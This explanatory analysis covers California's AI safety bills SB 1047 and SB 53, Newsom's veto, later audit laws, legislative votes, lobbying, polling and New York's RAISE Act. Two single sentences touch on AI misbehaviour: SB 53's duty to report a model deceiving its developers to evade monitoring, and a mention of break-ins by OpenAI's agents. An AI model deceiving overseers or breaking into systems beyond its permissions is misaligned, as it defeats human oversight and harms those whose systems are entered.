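Views about regulation best explain what happened when the bill's text changed. According to Goldman, Amodei said in June that the bill was too early and that the industry should first agree on its own safety policies. By late August, after the bill had changed along the lines Anthropic had asked for, he thought its benefits probably exceeded its costs. His company had not become much less exposed to regulation in those ten weeks, and he had not suddenly started to fear catastrophe.

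The R Street Institute still opposed the bill after the same amendments. In an earlier letter to Wiener, R Street and its allies had objected to the "precautionary principle", which requires a developer to show that a model is safe before anything has gone wrong. Chamber of Progress went further and called the bill an unconstitutional restraint on speech because it would restrict the writing of code. People who hold these views can oppose safety rules on developers even if they think the danger is real. Hugging Face's objection was narrower. Its researcher Yacine Jernite told Goldman that making developers more accountable was in line with the company's past positions, but that the bill overlooked models trained by public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers.

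The opponents disagreed about what government should do instead. R Street and Ng wanted the law to deal with harmful uses. Ball (2024), in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, feared that rules on uses would burden businesses with disclosure forms and impact assessments. According to Wiener, some companies that objected to regulating models were also fighting California's bills on specific uses, which suggests that they preferred no regulation. Teri Olle of Economic Security California, who supported the bill, told Lovely that the real question was "Who decides?", and that the people now making decisions about AI safety could fit in a minivan.

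Telling whether belief or a stake in the outcome explains someone's position would require changing one factor and seeing whether they changed sides. Changing jobs can remove a person's stake without changing their beliefs, and LeCun kept his views after he left Meta. Congress could have similarly tested OpenAI's objection that regulation should be federal by passing a law with the same duties as SB 1047, but it never did.

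SB 53, another California law about the same dangers, is the closest thing to a test of the companies' motives. Neither beliefs about catastrophe nor the objection to state regulation gave anyone a reason to treat it differently from SB 1047. But its burden was lighter. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, it dropped SB 1047's liability for catastrophic harm and concentrated on transparency. Meta, which had fought SB 1047 hard, called SB 53 a step in the right direction, according to Zeff's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*. Meta's main objection in 2024 was therefore probably to the bill's requirements rather than to California imposing them. It is harder to tell whether Meta disliked the expense or sincerely thought liability was bad policy, because SB 53 removed both problems at once.

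Some groups' positions barely changed between SB 1047 and SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded Chamber of Progress as an opponent of SB 53 too, while the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology groups opposed it unless amended.

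## The veto and the law that followed it

Newsom gave the legislature three main reasons for rejecting SB 1047 in a short letter, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024): a model's size is a poor measure of its danger, the bill ignored how people use a model, and the bill lacked a basis in evidence.

He also conceded a good deal to Wiener. He agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors should face severe consequences. He disagreed with anyone who saw no problem to solve, and so rejected the view of the investors who called the harms science fiction. He also thought a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, while OpenAI and the House Democrats wanted to leave the subject to Washington. Because he had accepted most of the case for a bill like SB 1047, his veto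 has to rest on the three objections.

### Size, use and evidence

Newsom wrote that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones, or more so, and that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security". He was right that the bill left a gap. A model trained only on genetic data might cost a few million dollars and still help somebody design a virus, and SB 1047 would have put no safety duties on its developer. His claim about a false sense of security was a guess about public opinion, and he offered no evidence for it. A law on large models also would not have stopped the legislature from passing another on small ones.

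Newsom's complaint that the bill left out small models was odd given his earlier objections. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) reported that twelve days before the veto, he had publicly worried about the bill's "chilling effect" on AI development. The obvious way to cover small models is to lower the threshold, which would have put the bill's costs on startups. Mowshowitz thought a broader bill would have been even more likely to be vetoed. He quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who asked whether a single person in California believed the complaint was Newsom's real reason. Mowshowitz found that Dean Ball took at least some of the veto message at face value.

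Senator Scott Wiener's office likewise complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Both criticisms could be valid, because a rule based on cost could burden developers of safe, expensive models and miss dangerous, cheap ones. But someone who believes this should want a better measure, and Newsom did not propose one in time. Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while he could still change the bill.

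In his letter, Newsom came closest to offering an alternative when he suggested looking at where people use a system. He objected that SB 1047 took no account of whether a model worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He was right that the bill's duties did not depend on use, but they fell on the developer, who had to test the model for a few extreme harms. A shop that used the finished model to answer customers' emails would have had no duties under the bill.

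Newsom's criteria work for cases like a hospital whose software gives bad advice or a bank whose software refuses loans unfairly. Like Ng's and Howard's proposals, they would do little to stop a bioterrorist working at home. They could also create the paperwork that Ball feared from rules on how AI is used. Ball pointed out that one of Newsom's executive orders already required companies seeking state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI.

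Newsom's objection about evidence is stronger. He wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis", which presumably means a study of how fast AI's abilities are growing and where they are heading. Wiener called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no empirical basis, because leading AI researchers had helped to write it. But in 2024 those researchers were mostly offering forecasts, and a governor could reasonably ask for stronger evidence.

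But the repeatable tests SB 1047 required would have produced some of that evidence. The Legislature had also tied the state's guidance to that of the US AI Safety Institute, whose evidence-based work Newsom praised. He wanted rules that kept pace with the technology, and the bill's yearly updates would have helped with that.

Newsom's demand for evidence is in some tension with his refusal to wait for a catastrophe. In 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a warning that precautions based on thin evidence may prove useless, but that waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. Newsom chose to wait for a while and commission a study. Whether that was sensible depends on how long he waited and what came of it.

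### What he said before the veto

Before September, Newsom had avoided taking a side. When asked directly about the bill in May, he said lawmakers had to balance calls for regulation against the danger of overdoing it, according to KQED.

On 17 September, at Dreamforce, a San Francisco conference run by the software company Salesforce, he said, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." He thought signing the wrong bills over a few years could badly damage the state's competitiveness, and he described some of the other AI bills on his desk as "more surgical". But he also spoke of a "deep sense of responsibility" to address the more extreme concerns, which he said even the technology's biggest promoters shared.

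The Los Angeles Times article *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) recounts that Newsom had watched two leaders in the field argue backstage about whether he should sign. One said "absolutely" and the other "absolutely not". He told the newspaper that with a bill like this one, the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was". He may have been joking, but he does not sound like someone with a settled view of how cost relates to danger.

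Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, offered KQED an explanation that fits these remarks. Few people in Sacramento could predict what the bill would do to the AI industry, and with so many companies calling it dangerous, a veto may have looked like the safer choice. (If the bill's supporters were right about the risks, it was not.)

California's lead in AI comes up repeatedly in these remarks, but small models never do. The veto message reduces the worry about competitiveness to a few phrases about innovation, though it was probably a bigger reason for the veto than the message suggests. It is also a legitimate concern, and a governor can hold it without prompting from donors, because the state's tax revenue rises and falls with its technology companies.

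### Donors, colleagues and ambition

Many of the bill's supporters thought instead that Newsom did what rich donors and well-connected lobbyists wanted. Jeremy B. White and Lara Korte reported in Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) that Ron Conway, a startup investor who had supported both Newsom and Wiener, fought the bill. The Los Angeles Times lists Conway among more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who each gave over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall. White and Korte also found that opponents had hired prominent lobbying firms, some of whose principals had ties to the governor.

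Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* goes further, naming Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom, as a lobbyist whom a16z hired. It also relays reports that Conway lobbied hard to kill the bill and seemed to threaten Wiener's career. This is an opinion piece, so its account of Conway's conduct deserves more caution than the record of his donations. Nobody has published what Conway or Kinney told the governor, or shown that either man changed Newsom's mind.

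Newsom sometimes went against the industry. That year he signed a law limiting "addictive feeds" for children, although Chamber of Progress and NetChoice both opposed it. But the day before he rejected SB 1047, he announced his second veto in two years of a bill to require human operators in heavy self-driving trucks. He seems to have been more willing to regulate established products than new technologies that California hoped to lead. This pattern is consistent with either a sincere fear of losing that lead or a wish to keep investors happy.

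Newsom's spokesman, Bob Salladay, told White and Korte that the governor "rejects the friend-or-enemy framing about the tech industry" and pointed to the other AI bills Newsom had signed. Opponents of SB 1047 welcomed the veto. Roll Call reports that Marc Andreessen thanked the governor for siding with "California Dynamism, economic growth, and freedom to compute". Their approval is not evidence of why Newsom vetoed the bill.

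The nine House Democrats probably made the decision easier. A Democratic governor who vetoes a Democratic legislature's bill can expect criticism from his own party, and Newsom could point to well-known members who agreed with him. Pelosi, who is close to him, praised the veto less than an hour after he announced it. The nine are less likely to have persuaded him on the substance. He agreed with them that regulation should focus on demonstrable risks rather than hypothetical ones, but he rejected their argument that California should defer to Congress.

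Presidential ambition is the hardest explanation to test. Catie Stewart, a political consultant who used to work for Wiener, told White and Korte that angering technology donors is "a scary thing" for anyone considering a run for president within eight years. She was describing an incentive and did not claim to know what Newsom was thinking. Ambition also gave him a reason to sign, because polls favoured the bill and, as Transformer argued, voters might blame him if a disaster followed a veto.

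The facts about access and money are therefore fairly solid, but they do not firmly establish that lobbying decided the outcome. Newsom's public worry about competitiveness and his uncertainty about the technical questions would have been enough for him to veto the bill. The lobbying may have mattered mostly by adding to his worry about competitiveness.

### The working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three academics would help the state develop "responsible guardrails": Fei-Fei Li; Jennifer Tour Chayes, the dean of computing at UC Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. He also ordered state agencies to expand their work on catastrophic risks.

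Li's appointment annoyed the bill's sponsors. Teri Olle of Economic Security California found it "ironic" to put an outspoken opponent in charge of writing safeguards and doubted anything meaningful would result. Li replied that it would be ironic to write them without the experts who were building AI. She added that if her startup was a conflict of interest, so was the much bigger role that large technology companies had always had in such discussions.

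The California Governor's Office (2025) announced the group's final report in June 2025, three months after a draft. The three leaders summed up their approach as "trust but verify" (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The report recommended how to base policy on evidence, balance transparency against security, and decide how much regulation the field needed. It also found that AI companies' own reports showed worrying jumps in ability, which was some of the evidence Newsom had asked for.

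Olle's prediction was too pessimistic. SB 53 cites the report in its opening findings, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The two sides also began talking earlier in the process this time. Wiener had complained in 2024 that the governor's office did not engage with him, but at the signing he thanked Newsom's administration for helping to refine the bill. Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025) reports that Wiener tailored the bill to win Newsom's support.

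The report influenced SB 53, but according to the San Francisco Public Press, Wiener also softened the bill after technology lobbyists complained that early drafts contained too many constraints.

### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) addresses much the same dangers as SB 1047. It mainly requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to follow the practices they publish.

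| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing | Over 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning; no cost test |
| Companies with the main duties | Every developer of a covered model | Only those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates |
| Size of the harm | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
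| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | The company sets its own standards, publishes them and must follow them |
| Dangerous models | No release if an unreasonable risk remains | No ban on release |
| Full shutdown | Required for copies the developer controls | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement; the plan must describe the company's approach to using outside assessors |
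| Safety incidents | Report to the Attorney General within 72 hours | Report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Models used inside the company | Same risk limit as for release | Summaries of risk assessments to the state, normally every three months |
| Fines on developers for safety breaches | Up to 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, then 30 per cent, but only after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need for harm |
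| Other remedies | Damages, punitive damages and injunctions | None under the transparency rules |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | New protections only for employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Cloud companies | Must check customers who rent enough computing for a covered model | No requirement |
| Updates | An agency resets the computing thresholds every year | The Department of Technology recommends changes to the legislature |
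| CalCompute | A group plans it, once funded | A group plans it, once funded |

The biggest loss for SB 1047's supporters was the duty of reasonable care. SB 53's findings say that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the law does not require them to do so.

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue spends $150 million on computing to train a model and never publishes a safety plan. Before anyone is hurt, SB 53 is the tougher law, because the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million, while under SB 1047 the state could normally have asked only for a court order. If the model then helps somebody kill several hundred people, the order reverses. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $15 million as well as damages, if the company's breach had caused the deaths. SB 53 still allows $1 million per violation. (The victims could sue under ordinary law in either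 case.)

SB 53 also leaves gaps in what developers must report to the state. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the developer doesn't have to report the theft. SB 1047 would have required a report within three days if the theft had demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 does require developers to report when a model deceives them to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

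Each measure covers some companies more fully than the other does. SB 1047 would have imposed all its duties on a startup with $200 million in revenue that spent $150 million on a training run. Under SB 53, that startup has to publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect whistleblower protections, but the fines for breaking the transparency rules apply only to companies above the revenue threshold. A giant company whose training run costs $80 million would have been exempt from SB 1047, but SB 53 covers it in full if the run exceeds 10^26 operations.

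The law Newsom signed has the same faults he found in SB 1047's coverage. It still selects models by the amount of computing used to train them, and it excludes the small, specialised models he had twice warned about. Those models fall below the computing threshold, and the law applies only to "foundation models", which it defines as trained on broad data, general in their output and adaptable to many tasks. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law. Developers must state a model's intended uses, but none of their duties depend on whether those uses are risky.

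SB 53 addresses Newsom's objection about evidence much better. It followed an expert report, and most of its provisions are meant to give the state and the public more information. But it is less adaptable than SB 1047 because the legislature must pass a new law to change a threshold.

Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 also offers some evidence about his motives. In 2025 he still had Conway and the other donors to consider, and presumably any presidential ambitions he had held in 2024, so those pressures cannot have required him to block every law on catastrophic risk. His objections about coverage cannot have been decisive either, because he did not ask for a law that met them. The most likely reason for the different result is that SB 53 imposed a lighter burden, which would have appealed to him whether he was worried about competitiveness or about donors. He also had new evidence, and his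 office cited the "failure of the federal government" to pass a sensible policy of its own.

### Auditors without compulsory audits

An earlier version of SB 53 kept SB 1047's requirement for outside audits. Large developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they were following their own safety plans, and the Attorney General would have received the results. Lawmakers removed this requirement before the final vote. As of July 2026, California had still not enacted a law requiring independent audits of AI, despite several attempts, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

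The committee's staff found a possible reason in a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups. The groups wrote that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent", with no agreed procedures, no system for disciplining bad auditors, and too few people for such complex work. This was a fair criticism of SB 1047's timetable, which made audits compulsory a year before the state had to issue its rules for auditors. But the lack of an audit requirement also slows the growth of the profession, because developers don't have to hire auditors.

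On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws meant to build that profession. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a voluntary system under the Government Operations Agency, which would also have written SB 1047's audit rules. Approved "independent verification organisations" will assess AI systems. These organisations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess. McNerney's office says in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that the law carries out one of the working group's main recommendations.

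AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* describes a 2025 version of the bill under which auditors had to enrol only if they carried out audits required by another state law. If the final law kept that limit, the register will do little until the legislature requires some audits.

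Together the two laws supply part of what SB 1047 would have created, a way to decide who is a competent and independent auditor. But California's present laws do not require frontier developers to hire one, as SB 1047 would have. SB 53 requires them only to disclose how far outsiders took part in assessing a new model.

Politicians and companies had meanwhile become more willing to accept outside checks. MLex (2026) linked the two laws to the recent break-ins by OpenAI's agents, which made lawmakers less inclined to let companies evaluate themselves. Dario Amodei, whose biggest remaining worry about SB 1047 had been its audit rules, wrote in June 2026 that outside testing of frontier models should be mandatory and that the government should block the release of any model that fails. That would be stricter than SB 1047, which would have let developers judge for themselves whether a model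 was safe enough to release.

Illinois has gone further than California with a law that largely copies SB 53 but also makes large developers hire outside auditors every year to check their compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill in June 2026 under which federally licensed auditors would check large developers twice a year.

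## What the fight showed about each side's political strength

The supporters of SB 1047 won every vote in the legislature, but Newsom vetoed the bill. That makes it hard to tell which side was stronger, and the votes, the money, the polls and each side's access to Newsom don't all favor the same one. Later fights over AI laws, in which the two sides sometimes swapped roles, provide a little more evidence.

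### The votes

When the Assembly passed the bill, 15 members did not vote. The official journal of the California State Assembly lists members by name and not by party, but sorting the names gives this result:

| Assembly, 28 August 2024 | Yes | No | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46 | 7 | 9 |
| Republicans | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 48 | 16 | 15 |

Almost three-quarters of the Assembly's Democrats voted for the bill, but 16 did not, even though Wiener was a well-known member of their own party. A California bill needs a majority of all the seats in a chamber, which is 41 in the Assembly, so not voting hurts a bill as much as voting no. Most of the abstentions look deliberate, because 13 of the 15 members who abstained voted on both the bill just before SB 1047 and the one just after it. Abstaining let Democrats withhold support without openly opposing Wiener.

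The Senate's final vote was 30 to 9. Democrats then held 31 seats and Republicans nine, so the vote appears to have split along party lines, though the totals don't show how each senator voted.

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members of each chamber, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate (CalMatters, 2024). SB 1047 had three more votes than it needed in the Senate but six too few in the Assembly. Six of the nine Democrats who did not vote could have closed the gap.

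Most of the bills Newsom vetoed that year had stronger support in the legislature than SB 1047. Of the 189 vetoed bills, 170 had passed both chambers with more than two-thirds of the vote. Many of those were probably uncontroversial, so the comparison is a little unfair to SB 1047, but it does show that the bill's majority was solid rather than overwhelming.

Six more votes would probably not have led to an override. The legislature last overrode the veto of a bill in 1979, and Micheli (2024), in *Data on California Veto Overrides*, dates the last override of a single spending item to February 1980. On the day it passed SB 1047, the Assembly also voted 70 to 0 for another of Wiener's bills, on the companies that negotiate drug prices for insurers. Newsom vetoed that bill too, and Wiener called it "a really, deeply bad veto" but did not ask for an override.

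Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at several California universities, told CalMatters that a governor who has lost an override tends to veto more bills, especially those of the members who voted against him. Thad Kousser's explanation was that legislators were sometimes happy to let the governor kill a bill so that they didn't have to. The calendar was also an obstacle, because the session's work had ended in August. Micheli (2025) explains in *Considering vetoed bills in California* that legislators in that position have to call themselves back from recess and vote before 30 November. The last entry in SB 1047's history on FastDemocracy still lists the veto as awaiting consideration.

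### The money

California's lobbying filings do not show how much each side spent on SB 1047. Companies report their total lobbying spending and the bills they lobbied on, but they do not have to break the total down by bill. The Los Angeles Times found that Google and Facebook together spent nearly $800,000 on state lobbying in the first half of 2024, but that sum covered dozens of policies besides SB 1047.

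Google's spending then jumped to $10.7 million between July and September, when the legislature passed the bill and Newsom vetoed it. CalMatters (2024) traced $7 million of that to the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association, which ran advertisements against two bills that would have made Google pay for news. That left about $950,000 for everything else, and Google's filing named more than 30 bills, so its direct lobbying on SB 1047 that summer probably cost well under $1 million.

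Wiener, who had reason to complain about Google's lobbying on his bill, said that "it was not a tidal wave of activity" and that most of it took place online. CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) describes Google's $10 million as spending against AI regulation and the journalism bill, but the earlier breakdown suggests that only a small part went toward fighting AI regulation.

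OpenAI lobbied state officials for the first time in 2024 and spent nearly $140,000. Anthropic reported no lobbying expenses until 2025, when it spent more than $200,000. Yet in 2024 lawmakers adopted or partly met twelve of Anthropic's sixteen requests, and none of the bigger spenders did nearly as well with the legislature. The main thing Anthropic could offer was the chance that a leading developer would speak favorably of the bill.

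The opponents' larger advantage was in how many organisations and individuals took their side. In June 2024, supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one. Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* reports that more than 150 organisations and individuals eventually opposed the bill, and that a Senate analysis counted over three opponents for every supporter. Such a list counts a startup the same as a union with hundreds of thousands of members, so it measures how many groups a campaign mobilised rather than how many people those groups represented.

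Google also gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor on one day in September. By then the legislature had voted on SB 1047, and Newsom was not among the recipients. The payments may have bought goodwill for later bills, but they are poor evidence that Google's money influenced this one.

### The polls

Both sides commissioned polls, and the results differed widely. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), conducted for one of the bill's sponsors, found 77 per cent support for SB 1047 in May. YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) found 78 per cent support in September. Another sponsor paid for the YouGov survey, according to Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). In contrast, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported in August that 28 per cent of likely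 voters supported the bill. Rosenblatt's firm, Bold Decision, conducted that survey, and The American Prospect connected it to the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for stricter AI rules, ran three more polls in 2024: *SB 1047 Survey* in July, *Poll* in early August, and *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* in September. AIPI wrote the questions for the September poll with Dean Ball, who opposed the bill, after critics had complained about the wording of earlier polls.

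| Pollster and client | Date in 2024 and sample | What the question described | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, for a sponsor | 18–22 May, 800 likely California voters | Safety tests and reasonable safeguards against catastrophe | 77% | Not given |
| AIPI | 9 July, 1,000 Californians | Tests and liability, with arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI | 4–5 August, 1,000 California voters | The bill before the August amendments | 65% | 25% |
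| Bold Decision, for the Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August, 1,005 likely California voters | A new agency, fines on startups and lost jobs | 28% | 46% |
| YouGov, for a sponsor | 11–13 September, 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Nearly the same as Binder's question | 78% | 12% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball | 13–14 September, 1,018 likely California voters | The bill's main duties, with arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

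The two August polls are the most useful to compare because they came less than a week apart, both sampled Californian voters, and lawmakers did not amend the bill in between. Yet support was 37 points lower in the Chamber's poll. Opinion can't have moved that much in a few days, so the questions must account for most of the difference.

In its poll, the Chamber first told people that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. It then described SB 1047 as a law that would create a state agency to decide how companies develop AI models, and that could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats". It added that companies might leave. It did not mention safety tests or the catastrophes the bill was meant to prevent.

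Some of these claims were also wrong. The agency the bill then proposed would have issued guidance for developers to consider, not orders about how to build models. A first fine of $20 million would have required a model trained with $200 million worth of computing, which a small startup does not have.

Binder's question was one-sided in the other direction. It described companies testing their most powerful systems and adding "reasonable safeguards" if the tests showed that a system could be used to shut down the power grid or create biological weapons. It mentioned no objections or costs, so it is surprising that almost a quarter of the sample did not say yes. YouGov used nearly the same wording and got nearly the same answer, which shows that the result is repeatable but doesn't make the question fairer. YouGov also polled the whole country, so many of its respondents had no vote in California.

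The headline figure of 80 per cent came from a second question, in which YouGov asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill and did not allow the answer "not sure". The share in favour was two points higher than on the first question, and the share against was eight points higher. Undecided people therefore seem to have leaned towards a veto when they had to choose.

The poll that Ball helped to write is the best single measure of public support for the bill. It described the audits, the new state board and the lawsuits, then gave the opponents' case that the bill would concentrate power and harm open-source AI, followed by the supporters' case about cyberattacks and bioweapons. In response, 62 per cent supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it. In later questions, that 37-point lead shrank to 26 points when people weighed longer lists of arguments, and to 15 when they heard who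 was on each side. Those questions measured slightly different things, but the drop suggests that some of the support was weak.

Even people's answers about who should regulate AI depended on how the pollster worded the question. The Chamber's respondents preferred federal to state policy by 51 per cent to 25. When Ball and AIPI asked what California should do if Congress remained inactive, 47 per cent wanted the state to take the lead and 34 per cent wanted only federal rules.

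Few voters probably knew much about SB 1047, so most respondents were reacting to a paragraph they had just read. Such a poll can show whether people like an idea when somebody explains it to them, but it is much worse at showing whether they care or what they would think after months of advertising. In AIPI's July poll, 34 per cent were unsure what Newsom should do even after reading about the bill, and 47 per cent said their representative's support for it would make no difference to their vote. A governor could conclude from these numbers that a veto would disappoint many people but lose him few votes.

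The August changes to the bill also show how little influence the polls had. AIPI had found that 69 per cent of voters wanted the state to enforce safety standards before harm occurred, and only 17 per cent agreed with what it called Anthropic's approach of holding companies liable afterwards. (This was unfair to Anthropic, which had accepted some pre-harm enforcement.) Ten days later, lawmakers removed most of the fines for violations that had not hurt anyone.

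The polls give the supporters a real advantage. A majority sided with them on every question that mentioned the danger, and the opponents got the answer they wanted only on questions that didn't mention it.

### Who could reach the governor

Newsom has been close to technology executives for most of his career. The Los Angeles Times reports that Google's founders were on the guest list for his 2008 wedding and that Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, is his oldest child's godfather. Benioff shared the stage with Newsom at Dreamforce.

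Jason Kinney, the lobbyist a16z reportedly hired, was also close to Newsom. In November 2020, during the pandemic, Newsom went to Kinney's birthday party at the French Laundry, an expensive restaurant. The party became a scandal, and the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom’s friendship with lobbyist who threw French Laundry party brings questions* (2020) examined how Kinney could advise the governor while companies paid his firm to influence the governor's staff. The bill's sponsors do not seem to have had that kind of access.

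The bill's supporters did have some access to Newsom. He said the bill had "created its own weather system" of interest, and one of the two experts he heard arguing backstage had wanted him to sign. Lorena Gonzalez led the state's labour federation, which a Democratic governor can't easily ignore, but she had just lost a fight over driverless trucks and had called Newsom "enamored" with technology. The supporters' richest ally was Elon Musk, whose relationship with Newsom had soured as Musk moved to the right and threatened to take his companies out of California. Musk's endorsement may have impressed other people in the industry, but it seems unlikely to have moved Newsom.

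Supporters campaigned largely in public, through letters, petitions and phone calls. Opponents also campaigned in public, but they had people who could call the governor directly. This access was probably the biggest difference in strength between the two sides. It is less clear how much it mattered, because the governor may already have agreed with the opponents and needed little persuading.

Scott Alexander suggested on Astral Codex Ten that a16z got most of the attention online but was only one of several major opponents of the bill, and perhaps not the one with the most political influence.

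### One veto, two explanations

Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* attributes the veto to a pressure campaign by the technology industry. On this view, the opponents were stronger because they had money and personal connections, and they defeated a bill supported by the legislature, famous scientists and, at least when pollsters described it favorably, most of the public.

The other explanation is that blocking a law is much easier than passing one. Wiener needed majorities in a series of committees, 41 votes in the Assembly, 21 in the Senate, and then Newsom's signature, while the opponents needed to win at only one of these stages. They lost at every stage before the veto, although they got some of the text changed. Vetoes are also fairly common. Newsom rejected 189 of the 1,206 bills he received that year, nearly one in six. The veto therefore doesn't show that the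 opponents were stronger overall.

These explanations predict different things about later fights. If the industry was stronger, it should also have been able to pass the laws it wanted, and other governors should have vetoed similar bills. If it mainly had the easier task, it should have struggled whenever it needed a majority to pass a law.

The industry's allies needed a majority when they tried to ban state AI laws through Congress, and they lost in the Senate by 99 votes to 1. Child-safety groups, state officials and many Republicans had their own reasons to oppose the ban, so the vote makes the people who worry about catastrophic risk look stronger than they are. But it is strong evidence that technology companies don't always get what they want from politicians.

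### New York's RAISE Act

New York came closest to repeating the fight over SB 1047. Assemblymember Alex Bores, a Democrat, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the RAISE Act, which would make large AI developers write safety plans to stop their systems from enabling disasters such as cyberattacks and biological weapons attacks. The legislature passed it in June 2025. It then needed approval from Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat who, like Newsom, had blocked technology bills before.

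Many of the opponents were the same too. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported in August that a16z and Y Combinator were backing a "lobbying blitz" for a veto. This time they failed, and Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only after lawmakers had agreed to rewrite it. They formally did so the following March.

The supporters lost a good deal in the rewriting. The version the legislature first passed, much like SB 1047, would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law has no such ban. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, the same as in SB 1047.

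A governor who can veto a bill can also bargain over it, so opponents with access to the governor may gain something even if she signs. The RAISE Act was therefore a partial win for both sides. This outcome is hard to reconcile with the claim that investors could block any AI safety law they disliked, and it suggests that the industry could usually get such a law softened. SB 53 had followed nearly the same path in California. The New York case can't show how much of the softening was due to lobbying, because by December Hochul could use SB 53 as a model that companies were already preparing to follow, and she had a practical reason to keep the two states' rules alike.

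Illinois went further in 2026. Beauclarine Thomas, who handles relations with state and local governments for Anthropic, called the state's new law "the strongest AI safety bill", according to GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026). She was arguing for state laws in general because she thought the alternative was no action at all.

### The super PACs

The opponents spent far more on politics after the veto than they had while the bill was pending. Much of the money went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with the candidates they support. Leading the Future, a super PAC founded in 2025, supports candidates of both parties who oppose strict AI regulation. By July 2026, a16z had given it $50 million and Marc Andreessen had given another $25 million of his own, according to the Revolving Door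 Project.

In July 2025, Meta put $20 million into its own California committee. Meta and Google also each gave $5 million to another committee, California Leads. Altogether, AI and cryptocurrency companies spent more than $39 million to influence California politics in 2025, according to CalMatters, about as much as the oil and gas industry spent. Meta's lobbying alone came to at least $4.6 million, far more than OpenAI's $155,000.

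Smaller groups did some of the campaigning on particular bills. Tech Oversight's *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech’s Super PAC Surge* reports that American Innovators Network, which a16z backs, ran more than 90 digital advertisements aimed at California in three months, for a little over $50,000. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the large technology companies, called the advertisements misleading, but the modest sum shows that a campaign with a wealthy backer can be small.

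Supporters of regulation now have corporate money too. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates from both parties who want safeguards on AI. Nothing like this existed in 2024. The gift is little more than a quarter of what a16z and Andreessen gave to Leading the Future.

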